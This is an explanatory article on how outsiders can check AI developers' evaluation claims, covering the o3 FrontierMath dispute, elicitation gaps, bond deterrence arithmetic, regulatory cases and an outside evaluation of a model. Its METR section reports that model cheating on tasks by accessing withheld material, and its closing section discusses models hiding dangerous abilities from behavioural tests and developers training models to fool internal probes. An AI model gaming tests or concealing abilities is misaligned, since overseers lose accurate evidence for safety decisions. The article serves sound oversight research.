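# Third-party verification and financial bonding of AI developers' evaluation claims

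## What an evaluation claim says and why outsiders doubt it

An evaluation claim is an AI developer's public statement of what a test showed about a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. It might report how many mathematics problems the model solves, how often it completes a programming job, whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, or how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Customers choose products based on these claims, and investors and regulators also rely on them. Hardly any of them can check a claim, because the developer owns the model, sets the test conditions and decides which results to publish.

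Third-party verification and financial bonding are two ways to make such claims easier to believe. Verification means that an independent organisation examines the claim, usually with access to information the public does not have. Bonding means that the developer puts up money, or gets someone to guarantee it, and forfeits the money if the claim proves false. Other industries have long used both. Accountants audit company books, and mining firms post bonds that pay for restoring the land if they abandon it. It is usually possible to find out whether the books are accurate or the land has been restored. It is harder to find out what an AI model can do, which limits how useful an audit or a bond can be.

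Published results seldom include enough detail to settle the doubts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that readers rarely learn the precise conditions of a test or whether its conclusions hold in other settings. Readers also cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

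### One score taken apart

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level mathematics problems by the research institute Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models from OpenAI and Google had solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the released model and got a score near 10%.

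Nobody has shown that OpenAI's figure was false, though a gap that wide makes it look like a lie. The statement "o3 scores 25% on FrontierMath" leaves out the model version, the test set, the elicitation, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. OpenAI's test and Epoch AI's differed, or may have differed, on most of these.

Two somewhat different versions of the model shared the name o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December figure probably came from a version with more computing behind it than the one the public got. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, found that the released o3 did significantly worse on them than the December preview had.

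The test sets also differed, since OpenAI ran o3 on a November 2024 edition of FrontierMath with 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290 problems from a February 2025 edition. The two also differed in elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model compute for a long time on each problem. Epoch AI's set-up lets a model run Python code and limits the text it may read and write to a million tokens (word fragments) per problem. Epoch AI raised the limit from 100,000 tokens in November 2025 because models kept running out.

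The number of attempts can greatly change a score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5, on the same 290 problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% at least once across all 32 runs. A press release could accurately report either number.

Scoring rules can also change a result slightly. Epoch AI gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a near miss. It also has to decide how to score a problem when the connection to the model breaks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ten of the 290 problems kept failing for technical reasons, and it marked all ten wrong, which could have lowered the model's score by up to three percentage points.

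Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have scored higher because it used more powerful supporting software, more computing time or an easier selection of problems. Epoch AI does not choose among these explanations because it had no part in OpenAI's runs. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, added that the o3 announcement contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, a detail most coverage missed. Epoch AI did not know what the higher score meant. The retest came out close to the lower score, which OpenAI had itself published, but the headline had used the higher one.

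The ownership of the test was a further reason for suspicion. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50 that Epoch AI would withhold, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the material.

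Problems held back from the developer allow a partial check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the solutions should do much better on the problems whose solutions its developer has seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a 2026 OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main body of the test (Tiers 1–3), the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. On the hardest part (Tier 4), it did worse on the problems OpenAI had seen, solving 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few problems, the Tier 4 comparison could have exposed wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage.

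FrontierMath has since stopped being a useful test of the best models. An audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version with 338 problems, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that scores rose across the board once the errors were gone, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Some of the models' apparent failures had therefore been errors in the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its new model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the tier's 41 unpublished problems. By 12 September Astra had also solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to a report from the Chinese technology press, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

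### Ability and inability

OpenAI's statement about o3 was a claim of ability, and one good demonstration can establish a claim of that kind. If a model produces a proof and a computer checks every step, we know the model can prove the theorem, and it matters little how many attempts it took or how long it ran.

Safety often depends on the opposite kind of claim, that a model is unable to do something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives an example in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A single success would refute this claim, but no number of failed tests can prove it, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have found the way to bring it out.

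Let A be the best score a model could get on a task under any elicitation, and let s be its score under the elicitation a tester tried. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, A is at least as large as s. Better prompts, more computing time or extra training may raise s, and with it the lower bound on A, but none of them gives an upper bound.

The gap between s and A can be very large, as a series of tests in the summer of 2026 showed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at them, so the company examined the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that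 the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted.

GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern with higher scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. On the standard harness, with the model set to low reasoning effort, the score was only 17.5%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that some researchers objected to the top score because it depended on proprietary software. The objection is strong if the aim is to compare companies on equal terms, which is what the standard harness is for, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. It is much weaker when the claim is that a model can't do something, because somebody who wants to know what the model could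 do in the wrong hands needs the highest score anyone can get out of it.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to look for those missing points. But a developer testing for a dangerous ability welcomes a low score and has little reason to check whether two settings in the harness produced it.

Abilities can also go unnoticed in models that millions of people already use. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, including whether "non-sofic" groups exist, a central question in group theory. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that users then put that question to two models that were already public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, and each produced a proof in its ordinary chat window. Knowing that the question had an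 answer may have helped. Still, a claim a month earlier that those two models could not do this would have been wrong, and no test then in use would have shown the error.

Claims of inability still have some value. If specialists spend weeks trying to help a model succeed at much easier versions of a task and it still fails, it probably cannot do the hard version. But the strength of the claim depends on how hard people tried to refute it, and readers can learn little about that effort from a published score.

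### How a true statement misleads

A developer can publish only accurate numbers and still leave readers with a false belief, for example by selecting which results to report. Astra's ten solutions came with computer-checked proofs, so the claim of ability was sound. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a more systematic test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none.

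OpenAI put the computing cost of finding its ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each, so a smaller budget does not explain the difference. The results differ partly because Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems for their difficulty, from those still open in August 2026. The rest of the difference is presumably due to the number of attempts, which is unknown for OpenAI's ten successes, so much the same model could have produced both that result and two successes out of 68.

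Selection also happens on a smaller scale. Each score in the results table of OpenAI's Astra announcement is the highest achieved at any effort setting, according to a note to the table. This convention is reasonable as long as readers see the note.

Weak elicitation distorts results in the other direction, by making a model look less capable than it is, which helps support claims that it can't do something. A developer might test for a dangerous skill with a default prompt, a short time limit and no tools, then truthfully report that the model failed. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside testers who repeat an evaluation sometimes find a model surprisingly sensitive to small wording changes that the original team never tried.

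Finally, a true claim can mislead by omitting test conditions, as OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra show. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those older flaws may have appeared in models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI published both of Astra's scores, but its announcement would still have been accurate if it had included only the first.

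Disclosure of test conditions can be brief. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* states in a couple of lines that one programming test used a fixed subset of 477 tasks and that the models ran at high reasoning effort. But disclosure alone does not let an outsider repeat the test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and the scoring rubric, which is often hard to arrange. Some of the material is commercially sensitive, and even with full access, the models do not give identical answers every time.

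### Remedies, and what a lie has to cost

The idea that developers should make claims that others can verify owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues that surveyed institutions, software and hardware that could support such claims. Brundage's later essay, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, sets the more specific standard that outsiders should have high confidence that a developer's statements about risk are complete as well as accurate. Completeness is the harder requirement to meet, because a developer can report only selected results, or omit the conditions under which they were obtained, without stating anything inaccurate.

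There are three remedies. Someone other than the developer can check the claim, as Epoch AI did with o3. The parties can commit to the evidence in advance, so that nobody can change it after the results are known; withholding some FrontierMath solutions was a simple version of this. Or the developer can risk losing money if the claim is false.

How much money? Suppose a false claim is worth V to the developer if nobody detects it. Detection happens with probability p, and the developer then gets nothing from the claim and forfeits a bond B. The expected value of lying is

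(1 − p)V − pB.

If honesty brings in nothing extra, the developer does better to be honest when that expression is below zero, which means when

B > V(1 − p)/p.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI trading agent that may misreport its risks to an AI risk manager. It also includes the costs of preparing honest and false reports. The printed inequality swaps those two costs, but the paper's payoffs imply that if honest work costs an extra c, the bond must grow by c/p. At p = 0.1, a developer that could save $5 million by skipping careful testing would need a bond $50 million larger.

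The formula assumes that the developer loses its gain when it is caught. It may not. A company that has already signed up customers or raised capital on the strength of a false claim could keep most of the benefit, and the bond must then exceed V/p. For a false claim worth $100 million, the two cases give these figures:

| Probability of detection | Bond must exceed, if the gain is lost | Bond must exceed, if the gain is kept |
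|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.1 | $900 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01 | $9.9 billion | $10 billion |

The deterrent is the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the size of the bond, B, so no bond is large enough if p = 0. Raising p from 1% to 10% reduces the bond needed to deter a lie worth $100 million from $10 billion to $1 billion. Very large bonds also put honest developers at risk, because a developer could lose the whole amount if someone wrongly rules against it.

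The reason for a low p also matters, because p is the chance that somebody examines the claim multiplied by the chance that the examination exposes a falsehood. In Bańka and Chudziak's simulations, occasional spot checks kept bad approvals rare, but the auditor could compare each statement with a known limit, so a check was likely to find the problem. Tax inspectors are in a similar position, and they can make up for rare audits with heavy fines or audit more often.

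For a claim of inability, the second factor, the chance that an audit exposes a false claim, is the weak one. The auditor may test every model and still miss the ability, or may get no usable number, as happened to the evaluator METR with GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating the audit adds little if each auditor uses the same prompts and runs into the same obstacles. If an audit would expose only one false claim in ten, auditing every claim still leaves p at 0.1 and the bond at more than $900 million.

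## When a false accuracy claim reaches a regulator: Workado, Pieces Technologies and California's SB 53

Ordinary US law already covers some false claims about AI, whether or not a developer has posted a bond. Federal and Texas regulators have pursued companies over accuracy figures, and California has a law covering developers of the most powerful models. The money at stake in all three is far less than the bonds that the deterrence condition requires.

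### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, offered a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Light use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

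The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, traced the 98.3% figure to its origin. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had named it an academic detector. They also published test results for academic text, other text and a mixture. Workado took its figure from the academic results and never tested the tool on the marketing copy and other everyday prose that its customers typically submitted.

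On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Accuracy covers both human and AI text, while the 53.2% covers AI text alone. The FTC conflated the two when it announced the case in April 2025, giving 53% as the accuracy shown by "independent testing." If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the model must have classified about 96% of the human ones correctly. In that case, it missed nearly half of the AI text but rarely mislabeled human writing, an error that could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating.

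The 98.3% figure seems to have been a genuine result, but it became deceptive because Workado did not say what kind of text it applied to. The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. The second alternative is easier to prove because the regulator does not have to establish the tool's actual accuracy. It was easier still here because the contrary results were on the public internet.

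Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025, fourteen months after the advertisements stopped. For 20 years, the company may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI-detection product unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It must keep its test data and protocols, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected use, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, and any results that contradict a claim. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports for the first few years. The order imposes no fine and requires no refunds, so Workado kept any revenue it had earned from the claim.

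Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined, replying that the evidence could include independent tests but that the order's existing terms were sufficient. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had also described a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the order doesn't include it. The FTC can demand to see Workado's evidence, but customers can't.

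### Pieces Technologies and the severe hallucination

The FTC had a second figure to compare with the advertised one, but the Texas attorney general's office announced none in its case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. A hallucination here is a false statement that the software presents as fact. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, or one in a thousand, and that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. The Texas investigation concerned a figure a hundred times lower, less than one per 100,000.

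The 2023 announcement does not define "severe", identify who checked the summaries, or give the number they read. The company also advertised the same figure, less than 0.001%, as its "critical hallucination rate". Without a fixed definition, a company can lower its rate by reclassifying some errors as minor. The problem also arises outside medicine. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study of AI tools for legal research, notes that companies claiming to avoid or eliminate hallucinations used the word inconsistently and in ways that might not match what users expect.

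Even with a good definition, such a low rate takes a lot of work to verify. Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r only if (1 − r)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which requires n to be at least about 3/r. That is about 3,000 summaries for a rate of one in 1,000, and 300,000 for one in 100,000. At five minutes each, reading 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, and the reviewers would have to notice every severe error in them.

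In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General described Pieces Technologies' metrics as "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's product. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them.

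Pieces paid nothing under the settlement, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* confirms. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, and the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section lets the state require a company to return money to those affected as a condition of such a settlement. About a week before the settlement became public, Pieces had announced a $25 million funding round in which two health systems were prominent investors. It is unclear whether the disputed figure helped Pieces raise that money.

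Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the company says the state can end it after one year. The agreement did not establish whether the hallucination rate was ever below one in 100,000.

### California's rule for frontier developers

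The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers claims about catastrophic risk, which neither company was making. It forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

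The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A false statement that a model cannot help anyone build such a weapon would therefore probably break the rule.

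California's attorney general enforces the Act through civil penalties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The Act was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A bill's legislative history would not show a later repeal or court order, so it does not establish whether the rule is still in force in December 2026.

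With a penalty of B in place of a bond, the deterrence condition from the previous section can be rearranged to give the most valuable lie that the penalty deters:

V < Bp/(1 − p).

For B = $1 million and an even chance of detection, the limit is $1 million. If the chance is one in ten, the limit falls to about $111,000. Deterring a lie worth $100 million would require a chance of detection above 99%. If the developer keeps its gain when caught, as Workado did, the limit is pB, and even certain detection would not deter a lie worth more than $1 million.

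Even under the original $10 million maximum, deterring a lie worth $100 million would have required a 91% chance of detection. A court might count several false statements as separate violations, but with a one-in-ten chance of detection, deterring that lie would take more than 900 violations at $1 million each. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million every seventeen and a half hours. A frontier developer that weighed only the fine could expect to profit from lying in almost any commercially important case.

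The legislature also passed up a way to raise p. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols from 2030. The enacted text instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and summarise how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. The law protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, and an employee who knows that the company concealed a bad result may be the most likely source of a case. But the late amendments removed contractors from that protection, and outside testers often work under contract.

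### Reputation, lawsuits and vague claims

Besides being fined, a developer caught lying may lose customers or be sued by investors, and its next claim will meet more suspicion. Pieces called the Texas press release "damaging", and the FTC made Workado email its subscribers about the case. B in the formula should include these losses as well as the fine. These other losses would have to make up almost all of the $900 million needed to deter a $100 million lie at a one-in-ten chance of detection. Losses that large are conceivable for a company whose large customers buy on trust, but neither case produced evidence of losses near that scale.

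Relying on existing law is also practical, because the regulators, courts and investigative powers already exist. Those powers are broad. Bracewell and Syed (2026) explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Texas reads its consumer-protection statute as covering deceptive statements even if no consumer relied on them and nobody was harmed. On that reading, the state can compare anything a technology company publishes with what the company does.

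Private lawsuits could add pressure before any new statute does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal weight, because US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not merely by what was customary. They cite a 1932 case over a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap and obvious test for a dangerous ability could be negligent even if its competitors skipped it too.

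A negligence suit, however, requires a plaintiff who has suffered a loss. A false claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability may injure nobody until someone uses that ability, and the harm could then be far greater than a court can repair. A single incident that met SB 53's property threshold would cause damage a thousand times the maximum fine. Kierans and colleagues also concede that developers' secrecy makes safety claims hard to verify and liability hard to establish, so lawsuits and lost reputation have the same low p as the fine.

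Regulators also need a claim precise enough to be proved false. Workado gave a percentage and named the AI systems it covered, and published tests contradicted the claim. Pieces gave a percentage for something it had not publicly defined, and the dispute ended without settling whether the figure was accurate. A frontier developer can make an even vaguer claim, such as "Our tests found no evidence that the model gives meaningful help with biological weapons." That can be true simply because the tests were weak, and it stays true if someone later gets such help from the model. The attorney general would have to argue that the claim misled readers about how thoroughly the developer had tested, and the developer could answer that it acted in good faith and tested as others in the industry did. Penalizing only false claims also gives developers a reason to make their claims less precise.

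The FTC's requirement of evidence deals with false claims of inability better than a ban on false statements does, because a regulator can find the tests behind a claim inadequate without first discovering the hidden ability. But the regulator needs an accepted standard of adequate testing. Workado's order relies on methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable, and the law firm Crowell judged in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that such standards were still being developed for AI performance claims. They are probably least settled for dangerous abilities, where testers disagree about how much elicitation is enough.

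## An outside test that gave no usable number: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

Some models look for a way around a test's tasks instead of attempting them. In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran its main test of ability on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's general release. Sol broke the rules so often that METR ended up with three estimates of its ability, the highest more than twenty times the lowest, and trusted none of them.

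Poor access does not explain the failure. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also provided the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up its Codex coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot on frontier risk. The railfree version can help a tester tell a refusal from an inability, and the reasoning text can help show how the model reached its answer.

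### From task results to a time horizon

METR's test estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Training a simple classifier takes them about 45 minutes, The Decoder reports, and training a robust image model about four hours. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time t:

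P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon is h, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) corrects the common misreading that a horizon of 11 hours means the model works for 11 hours.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the method needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Without failures, the results set no upper limit on the estimate. METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has few tasks hard enough for the best models to fail. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

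A simplified case shows how much the estimate can depend on those five tasks. Suppose β is 1 and the estimate uses only five 16-hour tasks, each attempted once. If the model solves a share p of them, the formula gives h = 16p/(1 − p). Three successes give a horizon of 24 hours, four give 64 hours, and five give no finite estimate. The real calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which steadies the result, but they provide little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

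Leading models had reached this part of the scale before Sol. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, and reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the noise in the Opus figure seriously.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR (2026) moved to the 1.1 suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

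### Three scoring rules, three answers

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In general terms, Sol found ways to see material that METR had meant to keep from it, which let it score well without doing the work. Depending on how METR scored those attempts, the same set of runs gave these results:

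| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Counting the attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had found no shortcut. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do, and leaves so few failures that the estimate, nearly seven 40-hour weeks, is far outside the range in which METR considers the suite reliable.

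Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It also assumes that the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the rest if it hadn't cheated, which is wrong if a model tends to cheat when it is stuck. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect even the rate of cheating. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again might recover the missing data, although a model that found those loopholes may find others.

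The results still support a claim about what Sol can do. With every cheating attempt marked as a failure, the interval starts at five hours, so Sol can probably do a good deal of software work that takes a skilled person half a day. A claim about what Sol cannot do needs an upper limit, which ranges from 40 hours to 11,400 hours depending on the scoring rule. If OpenAI had posted a bond on the promise that Sol's horizon was below 24 hours, it would have kept the money under METR's standard rule and lost it under either of the other two.

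Seven months earlier, METR had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same kind of agreement. METR's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval is wide, but it could still have helped someone decide whether the model was dangerous.

### The conclusion METR still drew

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also believed Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research.

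One score that OpenAI published suggests the same. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 out of 100 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. But GPT-5.5's score was already so high that the test had little room to show a big improvement.

METR estimated that time horizons have doubled every 109 days since 2024 using its old tasks, and every 89 days using the new ones. A rough extrapolation at those rates from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 gives a time horizon of about 11 to 15 hours for an OpenAI model in late June 2026. Sol's result under the standard scoring rule is at the bottom of that range.

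This is reasonable evidence if the threshold is far away, because even a coarse measurement can show that, but it would be poor evidence close to the threshold. The company whose model was being tested supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend cannot reveal a sudden jump, which is one of the main things a test before release should detect.

Sol's later proof about non-sofic groups, described earlier, supports METR's comparison with other models, because Claude Fable also produced a proof. Sol's proof is less reassuring about how capable the best models had become in absolute terms.

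### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusion or soften its tone. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information now public.

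OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR pointed this out and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It defended the arrangement as a good way to work out the practical details of outside evaluation before adding the difficulties of formal oversight.

OpenAI does not seem to have abused its position. The post it approved reports a record rate of cheating and a failed measurement, and OpenAI described similar behaviour in its own system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks. METR also had no fee to lose, because it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models.

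The blocking right would matter most if an evaluator reached an alarming conclusion from confidential evidence, which hasn't happened yet. In the deterrence formula, finding a falsehood raises p only if the auditor may disclose it or can take it to somebody with the power to act. Readers of a reassuring report also cannot tell whether a less reassuring one would have been blocked.

### The argument that behavioural tests cannot be enough

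Better tasks might not be enough to fix the trouble METR had with Sol. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests are limited because they observe only what a model does. A model that hides a dangerous property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. The odds that a model is hiding something, after a clean test record, are

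prior odds × P(clean record | hiding) / P(clean record | nothing to hide).

If a model that hides something always succeeds, the two probabilities are equal and the odds do not change, so further tests of the same kind do not help.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. METR's conclusion about Sol is fragile in the first sense because it relied on a special version of the model and on information that OpenAI shared in confidence.

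They also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, comparing the access to a model that each one presumes with the access that independent testers usually get. In no case was the usual access enough for every claim involved. They gave California's SB 53 their worst rating because it asks developers to report on catastrophic risk but gives outsiders no way to check the reports. The survey is less reliable than the logical argument, because they checked only four of the 21 texts firsthand and wrongly say that SB 53, one of those four, has no civil penalties.

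The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper accepts that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present, and that they are often adequate for narrow limits on ability, for bias and for robustness. It disputes claims that such tests show the absence of something grave, such as a hidden objective or a catastrophic capability. The evaluation of Sol doesn't illustrate this point especially well, because it failed for a simpler reason, which is that METR saw Sol pursue a high score by forbidden means.

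A claim that a model can't do something may be wrong because the model held back during testing or because the tester did too little to draw out its abilities. To address the first problem, Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model to the test results. One source is a "linear probe", a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe could help show that a model was trying when it failed a test, but not that it would still have failed with better tools or more computing time.

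In the pilot they propose, an independent verifier would combine probes with two other methods. One disables or alters parts of the network to see which parts produce a behaviour, and the other compares the model before and after safety training. The verifier would repeat the developer's analysis inside secure hardware, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the check failed. It would test claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as a claim that the model refuses to give detailed help with a biological weapon. That is a claim about safeguards, and a model that refuses may still be able to help.

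According to the paper, probes and smaller-scale tests of this kind are feasible today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet feasible on the largest models. The paper also gives weight to the objection that evidence from inside a model may be as fragile as test results. A probe can give the same reading every time without tracking the mechanism that matters, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. The paper's answer is that three independent methods are harder to fool than one, and that governments should demand weaker claims if the pilot fails.

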